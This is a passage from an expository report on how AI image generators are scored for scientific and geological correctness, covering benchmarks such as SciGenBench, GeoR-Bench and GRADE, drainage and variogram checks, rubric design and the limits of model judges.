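In *Scientific Image Synthesis*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared these scores with a test of whether a picture contains the right information. Their benchmark, SciGenBench, has about 1,400 written problems from mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and a general category, covering 25 types of picture such as circuit diagrams, crystal structures and food webs. A system must draw the situation a problem describes without giving away the solution.

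Google's Gemini 3 Flash turned the facts in each problem into short, single-answer questions about the picture. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, then tried to answer every question four times without seeing a picture. If it answered a question correctly all four times, Lin and colleagues discarded that question, because a picture wasn't needed to answer it. They kept the problems with the most remaining questions, and experts reviewed the result.

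Gemini 3 Flash marks a generated picture by using it to answer the questions. The inverse validation rate is the share of pictures for which the model gets every answer right. Lin and colleagues also had the model grade each picture from 0 to 2 on five criteria, and the next section covers this kind of marking.

The study tested ordinary image generators, which drew the picture directly from the text, and a method called ImgCoder, in which a language model listed the objects, layout and labels, then wrote a Python program to draw them. If the program crashed, the model got up to three more attempts before the system returned a blank picture.

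| System | Validation rate | FID | CLIP | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 31% | 93.3 | 25.0 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-Image | 39% | 120.4 | 25.0 | 0.78 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 43% | 77.3 | 25.1 | 0.84 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 64% | 112.5 | 25.2 | 0.88 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 73% | 87.7 | 25.0 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3, writing code | 56% | 121.6 | 25.2 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, writing code | 77% | 117.8 | 25.2 | 0.85 |
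| Gemini 3 Pro, writing code | 78% | 107.7 | 25.2 | 0.86 |

GPT-Image-1 had the best FID, yet fewer than half of its pictures passed validation. Gemini 3 Pro's code had the best validation rate but a much worse FID. Across all 11 systems, the rank correlation between a good FID and a good validation rate was about −0.16, so FID did not predict which systems drew the facts correctly. CLIP scores barely differed, ranging from 25.0 to 25.2.

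The comparison isn't perfect, because FID, CLIP and SSIM come from a separate subset of physics problems that have real diagrams. The paper's text also gives GPT-Image-1 an FID of 70.7, not 77.3, though the model has the lowest FID either way.

Part of the FID gap probably comes from image sharpness rather than scientific content. Lin and colleagues found that every system's pictures had more fine, sharp detail than the real diagrams, and suggest that the real ones had lost it through printing and scanning. A system might therefore improve its FID by making its pictures less sharp.

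Writing code helped most where positions had to be exact. Asked to plot y = x ln x, Nano Banana Pro drew a smooth, believable curve that crossed the axis and turned in the wrong places. A program calculates each point, so its curve crosses at x = 1 and reaches its lowest point at x ≈ 0.37. Nano Banana Pro drew a better picture of a hand pulling a spring than the code did, which produced only a flat outline. Lin and colleagues conclude that direct drawing also does better in biology. Their graders' marks support this, but the validation rates don't, since Gemini 3 Flash's code passed 80 percent of the time in biology and Nano Banana Pro's images passed 75 percent of the time.

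For geology, the code method is much better suited to cross-sections than to photographs. A program would draw a larch wood poorly, but it can draw two folded beds at exactly the same length, which would avoid the 1.5-kilometre mismatch in the earlier example.

One wrong answer fails a picture, so the validation rate is lower for pictures with more questions. If each answer is right 95 percent of the time, a picture with five questions passes 77 percent of the time and one with ten passes 60 percent. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, answered them and graded the pictures, so a consistent mistake could affect every step of the test. It may also be better at reading pictures made by related models.

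Lin and colleagues checked the results against human votes. For 500 problems, ten people with scientific training compared pairs of pictures using the same criteria as the automatic grader. The Elo ratings calculated from their votes closely matched the validation rates. So a preference ranking can reflect correctness if the voters know the subject and are told to look for errors.

A landscape test copied from SciGenBench would still leave out questions about rules that every real scene obeys, because SciGenBench removes questions a model can answer without a picture. For example, GPT-5-nano would presumably answer yes to "Does the river flow downhill?" all four times, so the filter would remove it. The filter works well for facts specific to one picture, such as the angle of a ramp.

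Lin and colleagues also measured how useful the pictures were for training another model. That model's average score on two sets of mathematics problems rose from 54.5 to 57.1 percent with Qwen-Image's diagrams and to 58.1 percent with Nano Banana Pro's. Qwen-Image's diagrams failed validation most of the time but gave almost three-quarters of the improvement that Nano Banana Pro's did, so usefulness for training is a poor measure of correctness.

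### Two patterns with the same variogram

Geologists who simulate buried rock had a similar problem with a much older score. They often describe a rock pattern by its variogram, half the average squared difference between points a distance h apart:

γ(h) = ½E[(Z(x+h) − Z(x))²]

Z(x) is a property of the rock at point x, and E means the average over all pairs of points h apart. If Z is 1 for sand and 0 for mud, γ(h) is half the probability that two such points contain different sediments. It is small when h is small, because nearby points tend to match, and usually rises as h increases.

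Suppose a map shows a grid of mud squares 7 metres wide, separated by sand channels 3 metres wide. A line drawn along the grid passes through mud squares in 70 percent of positions. On those lines, 60 percent of pairs of points 3 metres apart have one point in sand and one in mud, so γ(3) = ½ × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.21.

Swapping the sand and the mud leaves the variogram identical at every distance and in every direction, because any two points that differed before still differ. The share of sand hardly changes, falling from 51 percent to 49. But in the first map water can flow from one side to the other through connected sand channels, while in the second every patch of sand is sealed inside mud. This difference matters a great deal when drilling for water or storing waste.

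The variogram misses this because it compares only two points at a time, and a channel is a relation among many points. Multiple-point statistics, which Sebastien Strebelle published in 2002, records how often whole arrangements of neighbouring cells occur in an example image. The method can reproduce channels much better, but it may still miss a break if the arrangements are smaller than the distance over which the channel has to stay connected.

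### Shadows, lines and lamps

A program can also ignore texture and examine only the part of a picture that a rule describes. In *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) trained three classifiers to separate real from generated pictures without giving them the pictures themselves. One received only the outlines of objects and their shadows, another only the straight lines, and the third a map of each point's direction relative to the horizon.

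The three classifiers had an area under the curve (AUC) between 0.72 and 0.97. AUC is the chance that a classifier rates a random generated picture as more likely to be generated than a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Sarkar and colleagues also selected pictures on which an ordinary classifier, trained on pixels, did no better than chance. On these, the best of the three reached 0.80 to 0.84, depending on the kind of scene.

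This is good evidence that the generators of 2023 arranged shadows and lines differently from photographs, but weaker evidence that they arranged them wrongly. If a generator tended to draw rooms from straight ahead, a classifier could learn that tendency from the lines, even if the perspective was flawless. Heat maps did show the classifiers responding to mismatched shadows and bent window grilles in selected pictures. However, classifiers trained on pictures from one generator, Kandinsky 3, failed on pictures from another, DeepFloyd, which classifiers trained on DeepFloyd could detect. If the Kandinsky 3 classifiers had learned to detect broken perspective, they should have worked on both.

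*ControlVP* (2025) describes a more direct check for generators of the same period. A building's parallel edges should meet at one vanishing point in the picture, but in generated images they often did not. This check doesn't help much with mountains, which have few parallel edges, but every sunlit landscape has shadows that could be checked instead.

Newer generators draw shadows fairly well. In *Where Did the Light Come From?*, Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026) removed an object's shadow from real photographs and asked FLUX.1 Kontext, an editing model from 2025, to add one. They didn't say which way it should point, so the model could get the direction only from the rest of the scene, such as other shadows and the shading on the object. Three human markers judged the direction correct in 85.9 percent of scenes. Most models that analyse pictures did far worse. When shown a correct shadow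 beside a reversed one, GPT-5 chose the correct one only 54 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for people, so such a model could not replace the human markers.

Direction is only a coarse part of the rule. Küchler and colleagues tested the brightness of light across a whole room. They photographed about 1,000 indoor scenes twice, with a lamp off and on, then gave an editing model one photograph and asked it to produce the other. The model could reasonably choose a brighter lamp or a different exposure, so subtracting one picture from the other would be unfair. Küchler and colleagues instead divided the picture with the lamp on by the picture with it off, pixel by pixel, and standardised the result:

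S(X) = (X − median(X)) / MAD(X)

MAD is the median distance from the median. Suppose the real lamp makes three spots 1.0, 1.2 and 2.0 times as bright. A model that draws the lamp twice as strong but gets everything else right makes them 1.0, 1.4 and 3.0 times as bright. Both sets standardise to −1, 0 and 4, so the model's measured error is zero.

Of six models, Nano Banana Pro had the lowest average error for switching the lamp on, 0.81, and GPT Image 1.5 had the highest, 2.34. Both averages exclude each model's worst 20 percent of pictures. All the models made larger errors in places that received less of the lamp's light. The leading models therefore reproduce much of how light behaves, including the gradual fading that small networks might be expected to get only roughly right. But the method needs a real photograph of the correct answer, so it can't score a picture of an invented valley.

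### Rivers on generated terrain

Some generators produce elevation data as well as images, so a program can check how water would flow over the terrain. In *MESA*, Borne--Pons, Czerkawski and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on 1.3 million squares of the Earth's surface, each 10 kilometres wide. It generates a satellite image and a matching elevation model from a caption such as "temperate forests and mountains in Chile in March". They judged the results mostly by eye, since no benchmark existed, and did not calculate where water would flow.

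The usual calculation is the steepest-neighbour method mentioned earlier, known as D8 because each cell has eight neighbours. Suppose a cell 30 metres wide has an elevation of 100 metres, its eastern neighbour 97 and its southeastern neighbour 96. The southeastern cell is lower, but its centre is 42 metres away rather than 30, so the slope is 0.094 to the southeast and 0.100 to the east, and the water goes east. The program then counts how many cells drain through each point and marks a stream wherever the count is high enough.

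*Seamless High-Resolution Terrain Reconstruction* (2025) uses this method to test elevation models that an AI predicted for real places. It compares the streams calculated from the predicted heights with those calculated from the true heights, dividing the number of cells in both networks by the number in at least one. Small errors can lower the score sharply when streams are narrow. A stream one cell wide that runs one cell too far west shares no cells with the correct one, even though the error on the ground is small. The study also compares whole drainage basins, where small shifts affect the score less.

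A generated landscape has no real streams to compare with the result, so D8 can hide the error the tester wants to find. Elevation models contain small pits, so the program first fills every hollow until water can spill out. If a generator puts an 80-metre ridge across a valley, the program fills the valley behind it, routes the water over the ridge's lowest point and reports a river that never runs uphill. The tester should therefore record the depth of the filling. A few metres may be noise, but 80 metres means the valley should contain a lake.

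With a model like MESA, the tester could also compare the river calculated from the heights with the river in the satellite image. If the river in the image runs along a hillside, but according to the heights water would flow along the valley floor, one of the two outputs must be wrong.

Testers need to run the same checks on real elevation data, because measured heights also contain errors, and a generator's failures mean little unless testers know how often real data fail. *Novel approach for ranking DEMs* (2023) calculated channels from several global elevation models and found that all of them missed some real channels. The Copernicus model, which MESA was trained on, consistently missed the fewest.

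A program can separately measure whether a river network is connected. In *Connectivity-Informed Drainage Network Generation Using Deep Convolution Generative Adversarial Networks*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2020) trained an early kind of generator on 120-by-120-pixel drawings of drainage networks. One missing pixel is 0.007 percent of the picture, but it can cut off everything upstream. Kim and colleagues replaced each drawing with an 11-by-11 grid of arrows showing which way the water left each point, and then split the arrows into layers that made the links between neighbours easier to learn. The layered version gave the most accurate networks. Arrows also make scoring simple, because a program can follow them from all 121 points and count how many of the paths reach the outlet. If two neighbouring arrows pointed at each other, they would trap the water, and every point upstream would fail.

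River networks also follow statistical laws. In 1957 John Hack found that the length L of a stream in Virginia's Shenandoah Valley was related to the area A that it drained:

L = cA^h

The constant c depends on the units, and the exponent h (not the distance h in the variogram) is near 0.6. A basin with ten times the area therefore has a main stream about four times as long. If large basins were enlarged copies of small ones, h would be 0.5 and the stream would be 3.2 times as long. To apply the law to generated terrain, a program measures L and A for many streams and finds the slope of log L against log A.

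An exponent of 0.9 would clearly suggest a problem with the drawn river network, but an exponent of 0.6 is only weak evidence that the network is realistic. According to *Hack's law in a drainage network model* (2015), a random model of branching streams with no rock or erosion also follows the law, with an exponent of 2/3. The exponent also averages over the whole network, so one river running over a ridge among hundreds of normal streams would hardly change it.

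Checking the law also won't reveal whether too many rivers split between two basins. D8 never divides a stream, so the tester has to count splits in the drawn rivers and compare their rate with the rate in photographs or maps of similar terrain.

Some programs avoid these errors by design. Davis (2026), in *Plate-Local River Generation*, notes that diffusion-based terrain generators do not guarantee connected rivers that run downhill. His own program, which is not a trained model, traces each river downhill from its source and adjusts the heights until every segment descends. It passes the downhill test every time because he wrote the rule into it, much as ImgCoder's curves are exact because Python calculates them.

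### Geological images and groundwater

Measurements from real wells can test a generated picture of buried rock. Rashid and O'Malley (2026), in *Ranking Competing geologic interpretations via foundation-model-assisted generative hydrologic inversion*, used ChatGPT's image generator to compare written descriptions of the same rocks. Water levels in wells depend on whether the channels connect, which a variogram can fail to show.

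Rashid and O'Malley began with a case where they knew the answer, based on a rock formation off Norway that may one day store carbon dioxide. One description matched the rocks closely, one was simplified, and one wrongly described flat layers. ChatGPT drew 1,600 grey images from each. Lighter grey stood for rock that lets water through more easily, with white about 148 times as permeable as black. For each description, they trained networks to take water levels at 250 points and produce a rock pattern in the style of that description's images. A simulation then calculated the water levels that this pattern would cause, and they chose the description with the smallest error.

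Over 595 trials, the close description beat the wrong one 82.5 percent of the time and beat the simplified one 58.5 percent of the time. The simplified description beat the wrong one 65.5 percent of the time. The three descriptions rank in the right order overall, but single trials often reversed that order because different rocks can produce similar water levels.

They then applied the method to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a store for radioactive waste in New Mexico. Its operators once thought that the main water-bearing layer above the waste was sealed off from rain, but later saw its water levels respond to storms. Using levels from 32 wells, the method ranked the revised description above the original. The revised description's typical error was about 3.8 metres, compared with 4.3 metres for the original. Both errors are far larger than the half-metre of noise that Rashid and O'Malley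 assumed, so neither set of images captures the site well.

The result also depends on the prompts. Only the prompt for the revised description specified branching channels between two zones. ChatGPT drew what the prompts described, so the experiment shows that it can turn a geologist's words into usable patterns, but not that it can work out where water would flow. The simulation supplied all the physics, and it treats any arrangement of grey as rock. An image of layers that no geological process could have formed would still score well if the simulation happened to produce the right water levels from it.

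## Scoring images against expert rules

Only a few of the rules geologists apply to landscapes have a formula. A program can trace water across a grid of heights, but it can't easily check whether a heap of rubble could have fallen from the cliff behind it. For rules without a formula, testers write a rubric, a list of scoring points, and a person or an AI model marks each picture against it.

### Turning knowledge into constraints

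Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Visualization*, give this method a compact notation. Their test, KVBench, asks image generators to draw 900 concepts from high-school textbooks, with prompts in both English and Chinese. For an instruction x, experts' requirements become a set of constraints:

C(x) = {c_1, c_2, …, c_N}

Each constraint is a statement that a picture either satisfies or doesn't. The errors in a picture I are the constraints it violates:

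V(I, C) = {c_i | I ⊭ c_i}

The symbol ⊭ means "does not satisfy". The picture's score is the share of constraints it meets.

Under this definition, something in an image is an error only if it violates a constraint on the list. If the list covers only trees and weather, a river that climbs a ridge doesn't count as an error, so the test can be no better than its constraints.

A picture shouldn't lose marks for breaking a rule if the user asked for that. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in its image-editing test, RISEBench++. When an instruction calls for something physically impossible, the judge rates how well made the picture looks and ignores broken physical laws.

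A usable constraint can be settled by looking at the picture, covers one fact, and includes its exceptions. "The landscape is geologically plausible" is too broad, because a marker could answer it from a general impression. "The river runs downhill and the scree matches the cliff" covers two facts, so a "no" doesn't show which one is wrong. "Rivers do not fork" would fail accurate pictures of deltas, where rivers do fork.

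A list of requirements can also miss things that shouldn't be there. In *SciIR*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) write one yes-or-no question for every scientific term in a figure, then add questions to catch invented details, such as chemical bonds that don't exist. A landscape rubric could end with "Nothing else in the picture is physically impossible", as long as markers who answer "no" have to name the fault.

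Some constraints matter more than others, so testers often give them weights that add up to 1:

S = w_1 · s_1 + w_2 · s_2 + … + w_N · s_N

Here s_i is 1 if the picture meets constraint i and 0 if it doesn't. *GRADE* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to score edits to academic diagrams. In one example published with its code, the instruction is to shift a demand curve to the right. Moving the curve earns half the marks, and labelling the new equilibrium earns the other half.

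Experts then check the list. For GRADE, GPT-5 drafted the questions and weights, two specialists examined every scoring point, and a third cross-checked the results. A landscape rubric also needs testing on photographs of real places, because a constraint that real valleys often fail is wrong.

### A rubric for a mountain lake

Suppose the prompt is "A mountain lake below high cliffs in summer, photograph". A geologist writes six constraints and scores two generated pictures against them. In picture A, a stream leaves the lake and climbs over a ridge. In picture B, streams leave the lake at both ends, and pale rubble lies beneath an unbroken dark cliff.

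| | Constraint | Weight | Picture A | Picture B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c_1 | Every stream runs downhill | 0.25 | No | Yes |
| c_2 | The surface of the lake is level | 0.20 | Yes | Yes |
| c_3 | Rock layers continue across gullies, unless a fold or fault explains the break | 0.20 | Yes | Yes |
| c_4 | Scree lies below a slope that could have supplied it | 0.15 | Yes | Yes |
| c_5 | Scree is the same rock as the cliff above it | 0.10 | Yes | No |
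| c_6 | The lake has no more than one outlet | 0.10 | Yes | No |

Picture A breaks constraint c_1, and picture B breaks c_5 and c_6. If every constraint counts equally, A scores 83 percent and B scores 67 percent. With the weights, A scores 75 percent and B scores 80 percent, so B now ranks higher. Testers should fix and publish the weights before they see any pictures, because otherwise they could choose weights that favour the model they like.

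Neither picture meets every constraint, so both fail a test that requires a perfect score. But only picture A is impossible. A glacier could have carried the pale rubble to its place, and a lake can have two outlets for a while. An all-or-nothing rule ignores the weights, so an odd detail with a weight of 0.10 fails a picture just as a river flowing over a ridge does. If a failure is supposed to mean that the scene could not exist, c_5 and c_6 don't belong in the all-or-nothing part, and the tester can count violations of them separately.

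Some constraints won't apply to every picture. If the cliffs in picture A showed no layers, there would be nothing to check under c_3. Counting it as met would give credit for drawing plain grey rock, and counting it as violated would penalize an ordinary picture. It is probably fairest to drop the constraint and divide by the remaining weight, which gives 0.55 / 0.80, or 0.69. The tester should also report how many constraints applied, because a generator could otherwise score well by drawing mist over its rivers.

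### GeoR-Bench

Zheng and colleagues applied rubrics to the earth sciences in GeoR-Bench, published in May 2026. In every task, a model receives an image and an instruction, such as to show how a river delta will develop, and edits the image to show the result. The 24 task types, four in each of six fields, include cutting off a river bend to form an oxbow lake, predicting a snowline, drawing a cyclone that rotates the right way, and locating an earthquake from circles around three or more stations.

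Each item has a correct target image, and each task type has a rubric. For a delta, the scoring points might cover whether its front has advanced towards the sea and whether its channels split correctly.

Each edited image gets three scores out of 100. The reasoning score is the weighted sum from the rubric. The consistency score measures whether the model preserved what it should have, such as the style of a satellite image or the area outside the edit. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, gives both scores. A separate program, Q-Align, scores quality by checking for blur, distortion and similar defects, and does not assess the science. Strict accuracy is the share of images that pass on all three.

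Zheng and colleagues tested 21 models, including these seven:

| Model | Reasoning | Consistency | Quality | Strict accuracy | Strict accuracy, geomorphology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 79.1 | 95.1 | 71.8 | 42.7% | 20.0% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 76.2 | 94.6 | 75.4 | 39.2% | 25.0% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 71.4 | 96.3 | 72.0 | 35.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 68.1 | 94.4 | 71.9 | 26.1% | 7.5% |
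| Seedream 5.0 | 59.2 | 90.3 | 74.1 | 19.6% | 15.0% |
| Qwen-Edit-2511 | 48.9 | 62.6 | 78.1 | 10.3% | 5.0% |
| FLUX.2 Pro | 42.6 | 61.3 | 79.1 | 5.6% | 0.0% |

Other models besides FLUX.2 Pro show a gap between quality and strict accuracy. GPT-Image-2 had the lowest quality score of these seven and the highest strict accuracy. Qwen-Edit-2511 was the best open-weight model, and it scored higher on quality than any Google or OpenAI model in the test.

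Geomorphology, the study of landforms, is the field closest to the landscape test. It also appears to be the hardest field in Zheng and colleagues' results, although they describe atmosphere and ocean dynamics as the hardest. The highest score was 25 percent in geomorphology and 35.3 percent in atmosphere and ocean dynamics. The ten closed models averaged 11 percent and 15 percent, respectively.

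GeoR-Bench differs from a landscape test because it uses satellite images, maps and diagrams, and asks for a particular change with a known answer. Even for these tasks, a single answer can be too narrow, because a delta might grow in several realistic ways and the later satellite image shows only the one that happened. *Can AI Draw Science?* (Chen, 2026) avoids this problem by marking scientific figures against a written specification, which many different drawings can meet, instead of a target image. A landscape test has to work this way too, because there is no single correct picture of an invented valley.

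### How many images are behind the 25 percent

Zheng and colleagues describe 440 items, but judging by their percentages, they seem to have scored about half that number. Every strict accuracy figure for geomorphology is a multiple of 2.5 percent, which is what 40 items would give. With 80 items, an odd number of passes would produce a figure such as 21.25 percent, and none of the 21 models has one. The consistency scores for geomorphology are multiples of 1.25, which fits 40 items if an image can get half marks.

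The step size differs in the other fields. In atmosphere and ocean dynamics, for instance, scores of 2.94, 5.88 and 8.82 percent correspond to one, two and three images out of 34. The table below gives the implied number of items for each field, the best result, and its 95 percent interval.

| Field | Implied items | Best result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geomorphology | 40 | 10 passes (25.0%) | 14–40% |
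| Hydrology | 40 | 23 passes (57.5%) | 42–71% |
| Atmosphere and ocean | 34 | 12 passes (35.3%) | 21–52% |
| Ice and snow | 35 | 19 passes (54.3%) | 38–70% |
| Maps and spatial geometry | 42 | 22 passes (52.4%) | 38–67% |
| Earth's crust | 31 | 15 passes (48.4%) | 32–65% |

The total is 222. The percentages can't show what happened to the other 218 items.

With so few images, small differences in score are weak evidence that one model is better than another. In geomorphology, Nano Banana 2 has ten passes and GPT-Image-2 has eight. Over all six fields, GPT-Image-2 leads by 95 passes to 87, but another set of similar items could easily close that gap. The best score in each field also probably overstates the model's ability a little, because the top score among 21 models is usually partly due to luck.

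The broad pattern is more certain, because the interval for geomorphology lies entirely below the one for hydrology, although only just. Zheng and colleagues suggest that hydrology is easier because its tasks follow recurring changes in satellite images, such as wetlands filling and drying out, so a model that reproduces familiar appearances will often get the science right.

### What strict accuracy measures

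Like the validation rate in SciGenBench, strict accuracy falls as the number of constraints grows, so scores from tests with rubrics of different lengths are hard to compare. A model that meets each of eight independent constraints 90 percent of the time meets all eight in only 43 percent of pictures (0.9⁸). To pass 90 percent of the time, it would have to meet each constraint about 98.7 percent of the time. GPT-Image-2 could therefore score 42.7 percent while getting most things right in most images. Real errors are rarely independent, though. With the same 90 percent rate on each constraint, a model would pass 90 percent of the time if its failures all fell in the same pictures, and 20 percent of the time if no picture had more than one.

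Strict accuracy also counts visual faults, so an image with perfect geology fails if it is too blurred or if the model has changed something outside the edit. The share of images with correct geology must therefore be at least as high as the strict accuracy. It cannot be higher than the average reasoning score, because if 80 percent of images had full marks for reasoning, the average would be at least 80. For GPT-Image-2, the share with full marks for reasoning therefore lies between 42.7 and 79.1 percent. For Nano Banana 2 in geomorphology, it lies between 25.0 and 71.6 percent, so the strict accuracy of 25.0 percent does not show that three-quarters of its landforms were wrong.

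Similar reasoning scores can come with very different strict accuracy. GPT-Image-2 averaged 71.7 for reasoning in geomorphology and 69.2 in maps and spatial geometry, with almost equal consistency, but its strict accuracy was 20.0 percent in geomorphology and 52.4 percent in maps. Part of the reason may be image quality, which was 62.3 in geomorphology and 68.8 in maps. The spread of the reasoning scores could also explain the gap. If ten images each earn 70 percent of the points, the average is 70 and none pass. If seven are perfect and three earn no points, the average is also 70, but seven pass.

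Zheng and colleagues don't give the pass mark for quality, so readers can't tell how many images failed on visual quality alone. Q-Align may also give low scores to satellite images of deltas and dunes even when they are accurate. Scoring the correct target images with Q-Align would show whether it does. Publishing the share of images that pass on reasoning alone would help even more.

### GRADE and newer models

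GRADE, from March 2026, covers 520 edits in ten subjects, from chemistry and geography to music and sport. Each edit gets scores for reasoning, consistency and readability (whether a viewer can follow the diagram), and it counts toward strict accuracy only with full marks on all three. Nano Banana Pro led the 20 models in the original paper with 46.2 percent. Liu and colleagues have since added GPT-Image-2, which reached 56.0 percent. In geography, which has about 32 items judging by the gaps between scores, Nano Banana Pro scored 37.5 percent.

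GRADE's clearer pass marks narrow the range of possible explanations. A picture can earn 0, 1 or 2 for consistency, so any picture without full marks loses at least half of them. GPT-Image-2 averaged 94.4 out of 100, a loss of 5.6, so at most 11.2 percent of its pictures can have fallen short. For readability, where it averaged 98.8, the limit is 2.4 percent. The share of pictures with completely correct academic content is therefore at least 56.0 percent and at most

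56.0 + 11.2 + 2.4 = 69.6 percent

If the judge marked them correctly, at least 30 percent of GPT-Image-2's pictures contained a mistake in the subject matter. Visual faults can't account for most of its failures.

Liu and colleagues also report a relaxed score, which gives partial credit:

relaxed score = 0.6 × reasoning + 0.3 × consistency + 0.1 × readability

This scoring has a serious weakness, because a model that returned a clear diagram unchanged could score 40, with nothing for reasoning and full marks for the rest. Several models that attempted the edits scored lower, including FLUX.2 dev at 37.6. DreamOmni scored 44.3 although it passed only 1.0 percent of items, largely because, as Liu and colleagues note, it made few changes or none.

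The relaxed score is more useful near the top of the ranking, where it supports the newer result. *DisciplineGen-1M* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports relaxed scores on GRADE of 87.5 for GPT-Image-2 and 82.9 for Nano Banana Pro. The paper's main purpose was to train an open model on 1.2 million academic images and edits, many of them drawn by programs. With a language model planning each edit, the trained model had a relaxed score of 58.7 on GRADE, compared with 30.0 for the Qwen model it started from. This suggests that suitable examples can teach a model some of this knowledge.

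The published results for GeoR-Bench stop at GPT-Image-2, and OpenAI has released newer models since. RISEBench++, from October 2026, gives some indication of how they might do. It has 1,000 editing tasks and, like GeoR-Bench, requires full marks on three scores. GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst ranked first of 58 systems with 56.6 percent, compared with 47.8 percent for GPT-Image-2. On tasks that need specialist knowledge, such as physics or geography, Sunburst scored 60.3 percent for changes over time and 66.3 percent for cause and effect, up from 50.8 and 55.0. GeoR-Bench's 42.7 percent is therefore probably out of date as a measure of the best available model, but gains on general science tasks may not carry over to landforms.

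The next section covers how much these models improve when the instruction spells out the science, and what kinds of mistakes they make.

### Using a model as the judge

If each of the 21 models in GeoR-Bench edited 222 images, there were 4,662 results to mark. A geologist who spent two minutes on each would need about 155 hours, and would have to start again with every new release. A model judge is fast, cheap and always available. GeoR-Bench, GRADE and RISEBench++ all use Gemini 3 Flash as their main judge, so any weakness in it probably affects all three.

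To test Gemini as a judge, Zheng and colleagues compared its scores with expert ratings on 48 samples. For reasoning, its mean absolute error (the average distance between its scores and the experts') was 0.119 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.152 for GPT-5 and 0.180 for Qwen3-VL-235B. Gemini's error for consistency was 0.095.

The judge's average error was 0.119, with a standard deviation of 0.283, which suggests that the errors were very uneven. For example, the judge would get both figures by matching the experts exactly on 82 percent of images and being wrong by about 0.67 on the other 18 percent. An error that large can turn a clear failure into a near pass, or the reverse. A test based on strict accuracy should therefore report how often the judge and the experts disagree about whether an image passes.

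Liu and colleagues also ran this kind of check for GRADE, with five experts and 68 samples. Their reasoning errors and standard deviations for all three judge models match GeoR-Bench's to three decimal places. Two different sets of images would almost never give six matching numbers, so one study's figures may have ended up in the other. Until someone explains the match, it is safer to treat 0.119 as a result for GRADE's diagrams and the judge's accuracy on geoscience images as unknown.

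Other checks of model judges are not especially reassuring:

- In KVBench, a Qwen model wrote the constraints and marked the pictures, and it agreed with experts on 80 percent of the yes-or-no answers. Zhao and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.74, but with 80 percent agreement on such answers, kappa can't exceed about 0.62.
- Chen had GPT-4o and a Gemini model mark the same 46 scientific figures. Their scores for scientific correctness had a correlation of 0.62, and they gave exactly the same score 43 percent of the time.
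- Vals AI's *SAGE* (2026) tests how well models grade handwritten mathematics. In October 2026 the best had an accuracy of 56.1 percent and Gemini 3 Flash had 51.9 percent. Gemini 4 Argon, a much newer model, reached only 53.7 percent, so a newer judge may not be a much better one.

Marking mathematics by hand, like checking a river, requires a model to find a specific mistake in something that looks reasonable.

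Small errors by the judge add up under an all-or-nothing rule. If a judge decides each of eight constraints correctly 95 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, a flawless picture passes only 0.95⁸, or 66 percent, of the time, so a perfect generator would appear to fail a third of the test. At 80 percent per constraint, the level of agreement with experts in KVBench, a flawless picture with five constraints would pass 33 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from mistakes by the experts, who also differ among themselves.

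Strange results can also indicate scoring problems. In KVBench, Google's gemini-3-pro-image scored 63 percent on geography when the prompts were in Chinese and 14 percent when they were in English, although the prompts covered the same 150 concepts. In history, it scored 10 percent in Chinese and 33 percent in English. The model's knowledge of geography is unlikely to depend so heavily on the language. The lettering in the pictures, the constraints or the judge may be responsible, and a tester would need to look at the failed images to find out.

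### Shared blind spots

A more worrying possibility is that the judge misses errors that the generator tends to make. Both learn from huge, often similar collections of pictures. If a shadow pointing the wrong way is close enough to the training pictures for a generator to draw it, a judge may accept it for the same reason. GPT-5 performed near chance at telling correct shadows from reversed ones, as described in the previous section, which shows that such gaps exist in capable models.

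Suppose two generators each draw an impossible river in 30 of 100 landscapes. The judge catches 27 of the first generator's errors. The second generator comes from the same company as the judge, and the judge catches only 15 of its errors. The published failure rates would be 27 and 15 percent, so the second generator would look almost twice as reliable even though both made the same number of errors.

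The rankings are some evidence against strong favouritism. Google makes both Gemini 3 Flash and the Nano Banana models, but the judge ranked OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 first on both GeoR-Bench and GRADE. That doesn't rule out a smaller bias, and it can't reveal errors that the judge misses in every model's pictures. Chen sensibly chose judges from different model families than the generators, but this won't help with errors that all the families miss.

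Comparing the judge's average scores with those of experts may also fail to reveal such a blind spot. If only 5 percent of images contain an impossible river and the judge misses every one, it can still agree with the experts on 95 percent of the verdicts. The tester needs to use pictures with planted errors to measure how often the judge catches violations of each constraint. Geologists should also recheck a sample of the pictures that passed, because these include the errors the judge missed. If they find impossible geology in 10 of 50 passes, about a fifth of the generator's reported successes are probably wrong, even if the judge was right about the pictures it failed.

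## Telling missing knowledge from knowledge that is not used

A geologist can correctly mark a picture as impossible without knowing why the model drew it that way. The model may have misread the instruction or an input image. It may lack the geological rule that the picture breaks, or have the rule and fail to apply it. Or it may have planned a valid scene but drawn it badly. A better instruction can fix some of these faults, but others need a better model.

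### Four kinds of error

To find out why Nano Banana Pro failed on GRADE, Liu and colleagues compared its finished diagrams with the reasoning it wrote before drawing. They sorted the errors into four types, which also apply to landscapes. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a valley and asks what it will look like after a large landslide dams the river. A correct picture has a lake upstream of the debris, with a level surface no higher than the lowest point of the dam's crest.

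| Error type | What goes wrong | In the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | The model misreads the input | It gets the direction of flow backwards and puts the lake downstream |
| Knowledge | The model does not bring in the field's rule | It draws the debris, and the river continues past it as before |
| Reasoning process | The model starts from the right rule but works it out wrongly | It plans a lake ten metres higher than the point where water would spill over |
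| Generation process | The plan is right but the picture departs from it | It plans a level lake and draws a shoreline that climbs along one bank |

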